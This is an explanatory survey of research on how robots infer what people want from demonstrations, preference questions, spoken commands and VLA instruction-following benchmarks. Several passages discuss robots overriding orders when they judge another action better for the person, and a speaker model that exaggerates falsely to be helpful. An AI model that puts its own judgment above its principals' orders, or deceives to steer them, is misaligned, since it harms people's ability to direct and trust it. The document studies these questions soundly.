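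Merker and colleagues tested this in the coffee scene and in a kitchen scene where an arm carried a pointed utensil near a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief scored on average 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the kitchen scene, when the simulated owner had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A robot that only pushed irrelevant weights towards zero improved less, so discarding what the robot had wrongly learned from the demonstrations about neglected features accounted for much of the benefit.

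The robot can also mistake a well-taught feature for an underspecified one. It then discards a good estimate and does worse until the person's answers provide a new one.

#### Telling people what to look at

The robot can also name the underspecified feature and ask the person to focus on it when choosing. It then sets β to zero for every other feature when interpreting the answer. In simulation, this helped at first, but with one neglected feature the robot's performance later declined. A person who looks only at the laptop will keep choosing the path farther from it, which shows that the laptop matters but not how much extra spilling or delay the person would accept to stay farther from it. Because the robot limited the length of the weight vector, it had to shrink the other weights as the laptop's estimated weight grew.

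Twelve people then answered ten questions about simulated coffee paths for each of two neglected features, with and without the edited belief and the explanation. Both additions improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation (p = 0.002), and their workload fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. They did not significantly prefer either version.

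The explanation had a different effect here than in simulation, where adding it to the standard method eventually made the robot worse. Real people may find it harder than simulated ones to balance four features at once, so narrowing their attention could prevent more mistakes than it causes. Unlike the simulated people, they also probably didn't ignore the other features completely.

The study gave the robot the correct division of features and used simulated demonstrations, so participants never taught it anything wrong. It used animations because carrying out arbitrary movements on a real arm would be unsafe. A household robot faces the same problem, since a useful question about the laptop may involve a path nobody would want it to take.

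People who chose between movements reported much less physical demand than those who gave new demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100, p = 0.002). Their overall workload was also lower, but not significantly (17.4 against 24.2, p = 0.205). These were different groups doing different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

People can also tell the robot why they made a choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that one choice between two movements gives at most one bit of information and leaves the reason for it unclear. If every large box is red and every small one blue, someone who keeps choosing the large box may seem to like red. Their method takes a short reason with each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions", and trains the robot to attribute the choice to the part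 of the movement that matches the reason. After the colours changed, the learned rewards predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the baselines.

### Three other jobs for a language model

*Masked IRL* uses a language model to decide which measurements to ignore. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses one to decide how to treat an unfamiliar object, and FLEX uses one to decide how to edit the feature list after a complaint.

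| System | What the language model decides | Baselines | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked IRL | Which of 19 measurements matter for an instruction, and what a vague instruction means | A reward network that only takes the instruction as an input; deleting measurements outright | 44.8% less regret than the first baseline with demonstrations on a real arm |
| GIFT | What the person was trying to achieve, and which familiar object each new object resembles for that purpose | Similar appearance; similar wording; a language model that doesn't infer the purpose | Picked the better movement more often than the next best method, by 20% in two harder tasks and 7% in two easier ones |
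| FLEX | Which features to add, broaden or remove after a typed correction | Only adding; only removing from a long list; one open-ended prompt | Rewards of 0.91 to 1.00 in seven scenarios; the baselines' lowest were 0.59, 0.43 and 0.64 |

During training, Masked IRL adds random noise to each measurement that GPT-4o labels irrelevant and penalises the reward network whenever its output changes. The network thus learns to ignore these measurements, but can still use one if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters. Deleting the measurements instead worked well when the list of irrelevant ones was perfect, but poorly with GPT-4o's lists, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. This was probably because the network could never recover a measurement that had been wrongly deleted.

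When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person probably meant. Its answers included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. On six simple preferences, GPT-4o found all the relevant measurements when the instruction was clear, though about a fifth of those it kept were irrelevant. Clarifying vague instructions this way raised the share of kept measurements that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but lowered the share of relevant measurements it found from 91% to 88%.

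Amin and colleagues' method keeps the learned reward fixed and changes how the robot classifies new objects. Suppose a person has taught a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class. At the next lesson, the robot finds modelling clay and a toothbrush. GPT-4o infers that the person is packing art supplies, so it treats the clay as equivalent to the paintbrush and the toothbrush as a distractor, even though the toothbrush resembles the paintbrush in name and appearance. Without that inference, GPT-4o wrongly classified many relevant objects as distractors.

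FLEX splits the editing of features into separate steps because a single open-ended prompt was unreliable. That prompt scored 0.64 when the robot only had to add one feature, but 0.99 when it had to add one and remove another. In 105 trials of each step, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when broadening and 3.8% when removing. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. FLEX still scores high, so many of those errors probably do little harm.

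### When the language model leaves out something the owner cares about

In the coffee experiments, the researchers included a bowl as an object that didn't matter, but an owner might want the arm to stay well clear of a bowl that had been their grandmother's. The researchers prompted GPT-5.2 to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to reject it when in doubt. This favours leaving features out, whereas Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of too many.

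In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot never asks about a feature that GPT-5.2 has rejected. If GPT-5.2 has rejected the bowl and the owner steers around it in demonstrations, the robot has to attribute the detour to the laptop, the guest, the height or the angle of the cup. It can then learn a wrong weight for one of those, as the robot with only a height feature did when the woman pushed it away.

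The method in the sequel makes errors easier to correct, because the bowl keeps a weight that the owner's answers can raise. But the robot treats this weight as known, so it has little reason to ask about the bowl. If it also tells the owner to focus on the laptop, it sets the bowl's β to zero and learns nothing about the bowl from the answers, even if the owner chose a path because of the bowl.

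The demonstrations might still reveal the omission. An owner who protects the bowl will keep the cup at a fairly steady distance from it, and the variance test is designed to detect such steadiness. The robot could test the rejected features one at a time and ask the owner whether any that vary unusually little matter. The distance might be steady only because of where the bowl sits, but the robot could find out with one question. The researchers did not test this, but they suggest that the robot could name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter before it requests demonstrations.

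In ALGAE, a difference between the robot's path and the owner's gives some evidence that a feature is missing, but GPT-4o still has to guess which one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. With FLEX, the owner can type "keep away from the bowl", though FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense. Newer models should be better at guessing what most people care about, but their guesses can't take the grandmother into account unless somebody mentions her.

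The method of Amin and colleagues can make a similar mistake with an object that nobody has discussed. When the owner protects a laptop, the language model may infer that the purpose is to protect electronics, and it will then treat a handwritten notebook as a distractor. The same demonstration also fits the purpose of keeping liquids away from things that water damages, which would mean protecting the notebook too. Amin and colleagues note that the level of abstraction can vary unpredictably and that the robot does not yet hold back when it is unsure.

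Even a feature on the list can measure the wrong thing. When Merker and colleagues had a Franka arm carry a knife past a stove, the robot measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the edge of the stove and still score well.

A robot can also behave well even though it lacks a feature for something the person cares about. In one sequence of tests for FLEX, a phone lay next to a laptop. The robot had a feature only for the laptop, but keeping the coffee away from the laptop also kept it away from the phone, and the user in the example was satisfied. When the researchers then removed the laptop, the robot no longer had any reason to keep the coffee away from the phone.

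## Studies of what people mean by commands in words

In most of the work so far, an order has been a choice from a list of actions. An owner who speaks has more options. They can choose a path by saying "Go around the laptop", or they can say "That laptop is new", which doesn't specify a path but is relevant to any job the robot arm does near the laptop.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this difference with a game about picking mushrooms. In their terms, an instruction names an action, and a description gives information about the reward. In the game, a guide advises a tourist who will take one mushroom from each patch they visit. A mushroom's reward is the sum of a weight for its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and a weight for its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch holds three of the nine kinds of mushroom, which makes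 84 possible patches. The guide knows the weights but can see only the first patch.

The model assumes that the guide picks words to raise the tourist's later reward. If the tourist will visit H patches, the value of an utterance u is

U(u) = (1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unknown patch

and the guide is noisily rational, with U as the value. H is called the horizon, and a long horizon means that the listener will mostly act without supervision. The idea that people choose words for their effect on a listener's actions, and not only on the listener's beliefs, comes from *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021).

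Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted green mushroom (worth 3), a solid green one (2) and a spotted red one (1). The instruction "take the spotted green one" earns 3. Describing any single feature earns less on average. For example, a tourist told "green is +2" would choose at random between the two green mushrooms and earn an average of 2.5.

The description is more useful than the instruction in later patches. Only a third of all patches contain a spotted green mushroom. In the others, a tourist who has heard only the instruction picks at random, so that tourist averages 0.75 over all patches. But 64 of the 84 patches contain something green, and a tourist who looks for green averages 1.29.

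| What the guide says | Visible patch | Each later patch | Total for 1 patch | Total for 2 | Total for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted green one" | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| "Green is +2" | 2.5 | 1.29 | 2.5 | 3.79 | 6.36 |

An instruction helps the tourist more than a description if the tourist visits only the patch that the guide can see, but a description helps more if the tourist visits two or more patches. Instructions are more useful in the visible patch when patches are larger, because an instruction can always identify the best mushroom, which a description of one feature often can't do.

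### Literal and pragmatic listeners

A literal listener goes by the dictionary meaning of words. Given an instruction, it takes the named mushroom if there is one and otherwise picks at random, so it is an obedient robot that learns nothing about the weights. When told "green is +2", it discards every set of weights in which green has some other value.

A pragmatic listener asks why the speaker chose those words. People do this all the time. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them, because she would then have said "all". In the mushroom game, the listener calculates how likely a helpful guide with each possible set of weights would have been to say u, and then applies Bayes' rule:

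P(θ | u) ∝ P(u | θ) × P(θ)

This works like the inferring robot, but with sentences in place of actions. Suppose a patch has three solid mushrooms that differ only in colour, and the guide says to take the green one. Green is then probably worth more than red or blue. A literal listener given this instruction averages 0.5 in later patches, while one that has worked out that green is the best colour, and knows nothing else, averages 1.29.

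The listener needs to know the guide's horizon to calculate P(u | θ). In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated guides who cared only about the visible patch. A pragmatic listener that assumed too long a horizon generalised too far from remarks about one patch and did worse than a literal listener. Inferring the horizon along with the weights fixed this. Guides tend to give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long, so the listener can use the form of a remark to help judge how far to generalise from it.

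### What 99 mushroom guides said

Sumers and colleagues then recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 utterances. A tourist's itinerary showed the visible patch plus zero, one or three unknown patches, for horizons of 1, 2 and 4 respectively. The guides composed their advice from drop-down menus that offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and they never learned what the tourists did with it.

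As the model predicts, people mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. Ninety-three of the 99 people used both. The researchers scored each listener by the average reward it would earn in an unknown patch after one utterance. The best possible score is 1.75.

| Listener | Reward in an unknown patch | Regret after 25 picks with its own learning |
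|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one given the true itinerary, presumably because people did not behave exactly as the model predicted, even when the experimenters set their horizon.

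Pragmatic inference's whole advantage over the literal listener came from instructions. It raised the average reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions.

The gain on instructions is large because the literal listener gets little from them. Even the best instruction, to take spotted green mushrooms, is worth only 0.75 in later patches, because the literal listener picks at random when a patch has none. The pragmatic listener estimates the weights from the same words and can use them in every patch.

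The last column of the table shows another disadvantage of literal obedience. In this column, the listeners also learned from the mushrooms they picked, and regret is the reward they missed compared with always choosing the best. In 57% of instructions, guides named a mushroom that was good for the visible patch but not the best kind overall. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after it has learned that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

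The loss on descriptions comes from the model's wrong assumption that guides care about the tourist's reward and not about the truth. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) uses the same game to contrast a true but useless statement, "Red is 0", with a false but helpful one, "Spots are +2". A guide who cares only about reward can have a reason to exaggerate because the tourist's choices in these experiments are slightly noisy. Given one spotted mushroom and two that it knows nothing about, the tourist takes the spotted one 91% of the time if it believes that spots are worth 1, and 99.5% of the time if it believes that they are worth 2.

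When told "spots are +1", a pragmatic listener that expects such exaggeration gives substantial probability to other values, including +2. But the participants almost always chose true descriptions, so the literal reading was better. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model of the speaker. The loss here is small, but like the larger losses in earlier sections, it occurs because the robot reinterprets what a person said using a wrong model of that person.

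### When people are not trying to teach

The supervision model left out people who choose orders for what they teach the robot. Two of its creators, Milli and Dragan, later examined what happens when a robot assumes that people do this. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), they give the example of a person who shows a robot a path to a goal. The path could cross grass or stay on the pavement, and the robot has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed.

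If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking to the goal is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass, to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is as likely to be forbidden as allowed, then sees the person stay on the pavement. If the robot assumes she is just walking, it now gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden, but if it assumes she is teaching, it is certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If she was in fact just walking, that certainty has no basis, and no number of later pavement walks will correct it. Treating a teacher as an ordinary walker only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

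Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game in which the person and the robot share one payoff. Write H₀ for a person who acts for the reward alone and R₀ for the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does; otherwise the person would not have changed her behaviour. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching therefore gives the lowest payoff of the four.

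They then tested the robots on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people only had to score points. In the other, they were told that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. People who knew about the learner visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped back over safe tiles.

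As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour did with people who were. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the other robot, though the difference wasn't significant.

Part of the reason is that people teach in different ways, or forget to. The ordinary model fitted 89.7% of the people who were only scoring points, but the teaching model fitted 70.0% of those who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. At 90% the teaching robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

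A more accurate model of people would not necessarily help either. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which one model predicts behaviour better than another but infers the reward worse. This can happen because errors about how often people take an action lead to wrong inferences only when the action is ambiguous. A model can badly misjudge how often people take actions that reveal their reward beyond doubt and still infer that reward correctly.

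The mushroom experiment, in which pragmatic listeners beat the literal one, seems to conflict with these results partly because the two papers use "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers a reward from what the person does, and assumes only that she isn't teaching. The closest listener in the mushroom game is the pragmatic one with a horizon of 1, which reads a remark as being about the visible patch. This cautious listener scored 0.83, against 0.91 for the one that assumed a horizon of 4, as one would expect in a game where two of the three itineraries gave guides a reason to teach. An owner talking to a robot arm while on the phone probably has a short horizon most of the time.

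A robot could also learn which speakers' unstated details it can infer from context. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used a block-building game with two speakers who sometimes leave out a colour or a number. The builder can always infer what the first speaker left out, for instance by continuing in the colour of the last stack. With the second speaker, that guess is wrong in eight of 12 cases. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and each question loses 5, so asking gives a higher expected score whenever a guess has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. The best strategy is therefore to ask the second speaker 12 questions and never ask the first.

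None of the three language models from 2025 came close to this. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 asked 8.5 and 9.5, and GPT-5.1 asked almost none. But when the researchers had the models rate their confidence, all three gave lower ratings to guesses about the unreliable speaker, although Claude's ratings barely differed. In a version with human participants, half asked at least one question even though they got no answers. They asked the unreliable speaker questions on 37.1% of trials, compared with 27.5% for the other speaker.

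### Combining words with actions

A person's actions often make clear what they mean, which is why *Masked IRL* uses demonstrations to clarify vague instructions. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, give the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" There is no number in the request, but a listener can infer from the plates that the person wants three of each.

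The CLIPS system assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the robot, carries out their own part and mentions some of the robot's. For each possible goal, it multiplies the probability of the person's movements by a language model's estimate of the probability of their words. If the movements are four times as likely under one goal as under another, and the words three times as likely, the combined evidence favours the first goal by 12 to 1. CLIPS leaves the robot's own behaviour out of the calculation, because otherwise the robot's standing still might count as evidence that the person wants something that requires no help.

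In one set of 30 problems, a player had to reach one of four gems behind locked doors and asked an assistant for help with keys or doors. The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Probability of the true goal |
|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 |
| Words only | 0.55 |
| Actions only | 0.31 |
| 100 human observers, with both | 0.67 |

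CLIPS also went beyond the literal request when the plan required it. When a player asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, it fetched both. An assistant that interpreted only the words chose the right keys and doors much less often. But CLIPS works by checking every goal on a list, so it can't infer a goal that nobody has listed. A robot with a fixed feature set has the same weakness.

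*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system in which a language model proposes a person's possible goals as the work goes on, rather than choosing from a fixed list. A person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetch oats and fruit, which suggests fruit oatmeal or a parfait. BALI then plans a few steps ahead and picks actions that suit the likely goals. It asks a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled, when its uncertainty is high enough to justify the interruption. The penalty it assigns to interrupting is highest just after a question and falls over time.

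In 967 simulated cooking sessions, systems that used only words or only actions took between 11.4 and 13.4 unnecessary steps on average. BALI took 4.9 without asking questions and 3.1 to 4.1 when it asked about two per session. Most of BALI's advantage in identifying the dish came from asking questions. Its best guess was right 57.5% of the time without them, compared with 56.7% for a system that used dialogue alone, and up to 78.9% of the time with them.

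The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds, so the study does not show how BALI would respond to a person who reaches for the wrong ingredient. The tests on a real robot arm were three sessions with members of the research group, who announced each action aloud.

### Preferences that depend on what came before

Some wishes that are easy to put into words don't fit the usual form of a reward. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that carries apples and eggs to a sink and is asked to fetch a different type of item each time. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't express this request if the state doesn't record what the robot fetched last. In the terms used here, the robot lacks a feature that records its last job.

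Qian and colleagues have a language model write two rewards. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one. The other scores each movement, given the current subtask, so it can express a wish such as avoiding a stool only on the way to pick up or drop an egg. They compared this with a single reward written by the same model, GPT-4o, in three simulated settings. Among the rewards that still let the robot finish its task, these shares produced the requested order of subtasks perfectly:

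| Request | Two rewards | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 77% | 12.5% |
| Fetch a different type of item each time | 87.5% | 0% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 93% | 10% |

A single reward could in principle have expressed the chopping order, but the language model usually failed to write one that did. Thirty people who watched videos of two of the settings agreed with the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the robots with two rewards 4.76 for sticking to one type of supply, compared with 2.42 for the others. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers sorted the requests into wishes about subtasks and wishes about movements before giving them to the model, whereas an owner would state both together.

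### What the games leave out

The mushroom guides chose from 25 possible remarks, so a pragmatic listener can compare what a guide said with the 24 things the guide didn't say. Nobody can list everything an owner might have said about a laptop. Freedman and colleagues showed that a robot's inferences can be badly wrong when it is mistaken about what options a person had, and when people can say anything they like, it will always be somewhat mistaken.

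People also mix instructions and descriptions of their preferences in the same message. In the flight-booking game of *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), people typed whatever they liked to an assistant that had to book one flight now and better ones later. One person wrote that they wanted the American flight, then added that they needed the cheapest one with fewer stops. The instruction to book American could conflict with the stated preference for cheap flights with fewer stops on the next set of flights.

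People leave out more as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. The 750 replies averaged 9.1 words for one-step tasks and 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps, but the share of steps that people spelled out separately fell from 100% to 21%. Some replies named actions, some described the desired result ("all yellow objects should be in the left bin"), and some gave only the purpose ("I want the objects sorted by color"). A statement of purpose names no action and gives no feature a value, so it is neither an instruction nor a description in the sense of the mushroom game.

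The mushroom game also allows only one remark, with no chance to rephrase it or answer a question. *Distill* (2026) treats a person's first command to a robot as an imperfect draft, and its user study found that a suitable interface could draw out what the person meant.

Finally, the guides always knew what they wanted. They had to pass a quiz on the value of every feature before starting, and could check the full list at any time during the game. An owner has no such list, and may find out how much the laptop matters only when the cup is above the keyboard.

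## Tests of how current robots treat commands

Most of the robots described so far kept an explicit estimate of what the person wanted, either as reward weights or as probabilities over possible goals. Many robots that companies and laboratories were building by 2026 had no such estimate. They ran on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words directly into movements.

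*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It combines a four-billion-parameter model, already trained on images and text, with a smaller network that produces movements. The VLA receives pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It predicts the next 50 steps of movement, which take about one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then the VLA predicts again.

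Training maximizes the probability of the recorded movements given the images and the instruction, so the model learns to move as robots moved in similar recordings. It has no reward weights and never compares the value of following an order with the value of doing something else. Unlike a pragmatic listener, it also doesn't infer why the speaker chose those words.

Suppose the arm went around the laptop in every training recording that had a laptop on the desk. The instruction then doesn't help the VLA predict the arm's path, so the arm may take the detour even when the owner says to go straight across. An inferring robot might take the same detour because it concludes that the owner has forgotten the laptop. But if the owner orders the straight path fifty times because the laptop is old, the inferring robot will change its estimate and start to obey, while the VLA will keep taking the detour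 until somebody retrains it.

A robot ignores an order if its behaviour doesn't depend on the order. It overrides an order if it takes the order into account but does something else because it expects that to be better for the person. The proofs that disobedience can help people apply only to overriding.

### Asking for a different object in the same scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested whether robots ignore orders by changing only the instruction. They used six real scenes and ten simulated ones. Each simulated scene, taken from the LIBERO-Object benchmark, has six objects and one usual instruction. They asked for one of the other objects, all of which the robot could see and reach. Of the four models tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are VLAs, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

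| Setting | Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four models complete more than 98% of these simulated tasks under the usual instructions, so testing with only those instructions would not reveal the problem. If the requested object is worth 1 to the person and any other object is worth 0, the autonomy advantage (Δ) of π0.5 in simulation is at best 0.13 − 1, or −0.87. The robot has no reason to think that the person made a mistake.

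The models do respond to words when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. In LIBERO-Goal, a part of the benchmark where several tasks share the same scene, replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence cut every model's success from at least 97% to 12% or less. In LIBERO-Object, after the same change, FastWAM still completed the usual task 87% of the time and π0.5 did so 65% of the time.

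Jiang and colleagues also looked inside the two VLAs. A simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the network's representation of the instruction, even though the robot usually picked up something else. In one example, the request changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but the model's attention stayed on the tomato sauce. Unlike a robot with a missing feature, these models represent the request but usually don't act on it. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause.

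### Scenes that allow sixteen tasks

If robots learn to ignore words because each scene predicts its task, training them on scenes that allow many tasks should help. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the *RoboFollow* benchmark to do this. They measure the ambiguity of the training scenes by scene entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the task once the scene is known. It is 0 if every scene has one task and 4 if each has 16 equally common tasks. RoboFollow's 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, for an entropy of 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for four parts of LIBERO combined.

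Guo and colleagues trained nine existing models further on 3,750 demonstrations and tested them at four levels. The first level repeats the training conditions. The second swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction, the third keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into new instructions, and the fourth changes both. An Intent Score records whether the robot went for the right object, place or step, even if it then fumbled the movement. Averaged over the benchmark's four families of tasks, the scores of five of the models, and of π0.5 with the instruction left blank, were:

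| Model | As in training | Objects moved | New instruction | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92% | 56% | 39% | 36% |
| ACoT-VLA | 93% | 47% | 39% | 36% |
| π0 | 94% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| Motus | 68% | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 64% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| π0.5 with no instruction | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |

The last row shows that π0.5 could not guess these tasks from the scene and did use the words. But it seems to have learned many instructions as labels for whole movements, without learning what their parts mean. In tasks about spatial relations, such as taking the object on the left, six of the nine models scored 0 after the objects moved. Random choices would probably have scored higher, so these robots were most likely repeating a memorised movement.

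Several proposed remedies failed. Guo and colleagues tried a vision-language model that answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, compared with 3 of 20 for the one inside π0.5. A robot built on the better model scored 6% when the objects moved, while π0.5 scored 76% on the same tasks. Giving the instruction more influence while π0.5 generated movements made it perform worse, even under training conditions. More varied wording helped somewhat. When both the layout and the instruction changed, π0.5 scored 53% with five phrasings of each instruction, up from 42% with one.

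In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of that gap may reflect a difference in difficulty. The researchers also did not test whether training on more varied layouts would help, which seems the most obvious remedy for a robot that memorises positions.

### Instructions about how to do a task

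An instruction like "Go around the laptop" specifies how a robot should do a job it has already identified. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether five VLAs use such instructions. They collected failed attempts from simulations and had another AI model write a correction for each. They then reran each attempt with the correction, with a reversed correction (for example, "left" instead of "right"), or with no correction but a new random seed, which changes the movements slightly.

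| Models | Failed attempts | Succeeded on a plain retry | With the correction | With the reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison with plain retries is a little unfair, because both kinds of correction kept the random seed that had already led to failure. No model did significantly better with correct advice than with reversed advice, a comparison that does not have this problem. In a second test, a vision-language model gave the robots a new instruction at regular intervals while they worked. This lowered success from 69% to 57% for the general models and from 63% to 46% for the other two.

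Park and colleagues suspected that the models followed corrections poorly because of their training data, in which a single instruction usually covers a whole recording. If the same sentence covers approaching, grasping and lifting a carrot, a robot has little chance to learn what "lower" or "to the left" means. They added a sentence describing each segment of 43,771 recordings and retrained the five models. In comparisons of movements under opposite corrections, the retrained models moved in the requested direction in about 84% of cases and the original models in about 53%, where 50% is chance.

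The improvement was mostly limited to the kinds of sentence in the new data, which mostly described directions of motion and rarely mentioned sides or parts of objects. In one test, a transparent barrier, invisible in the camera images, blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction said which side was open. Every robot that completed the task passed over the barrier anyway. When the instruction said which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, the successful robots complied about as often as they would have by chance.

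In the barrier case, the order contains information that the robot can't get any other way. A robot that infers the person's preferences could also use this information, but only if it treated the order as evidence about the scene as well. All of these tests used one type of arm on short tasks in one simulator.

### More varied training

π0.7 had much more varied training data, and Physical Intelligence reports much better results for it. The prompts in its training can include the next step of the task, the speed of the recording, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot made a mistake, and pictures of the scene as it should look shortly afterwards. The model can therefore learn from many different ways of acting in similar scenes, because the prompt identifies which one the recording contains.

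Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave it three to six open-ended instructions in sequence, and it followed a significantly larger share of them than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It also did better on indirect requests, such as picking up the object a person would use to eat soup. Across the paper's experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks seen in training and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

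In two tests, the researchers asked π0.7 to do the opposite of what robots did in its training data. In the first, it had to put trash in the dish tub and dishes in the trash bin. In the second, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the data only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tasks, although on the second it depended on generated pictures of the intended result.

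These results can't be compared directly with the other scores, because the company tested its own model on its own tasks and none of the three studies above included π0.7. The results do suggest that narrow training data explains much of why robots ignore commands, which fits the experiment with added sentences. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data also hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

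A robot that follows instructions better is not always more useful to its owner. In the reversed clearing task, π0.7 scored well by putting dishes in the trash as instructed, but an owner who gave that order by mistake would lose the dishes.

### Refusing an unsafe order

Engineers can add checks that stop a robot from obeying a harmful order. In January 2017, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described such checks in the Scientific American article *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. Their small humanoid robot checked whether it knew how to carry out an order, whether it could do so at that moment, whether its role obliged it to, and whether the action would break a norm or cause needless damage. When a person told it to walk off the edge of a table, it refused because there was no support ahead. It agreed after the person promised to catch it.

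This robot overrode the order rather than ignoring it, since its answer changed when it learned a relevant new fact. However, it could not check the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz point out that a malicious person could have tricked it into falling. It also had no estimate of what the person valued. Programmers supplied its checks, as they did Weld and Etzioni's constraints.

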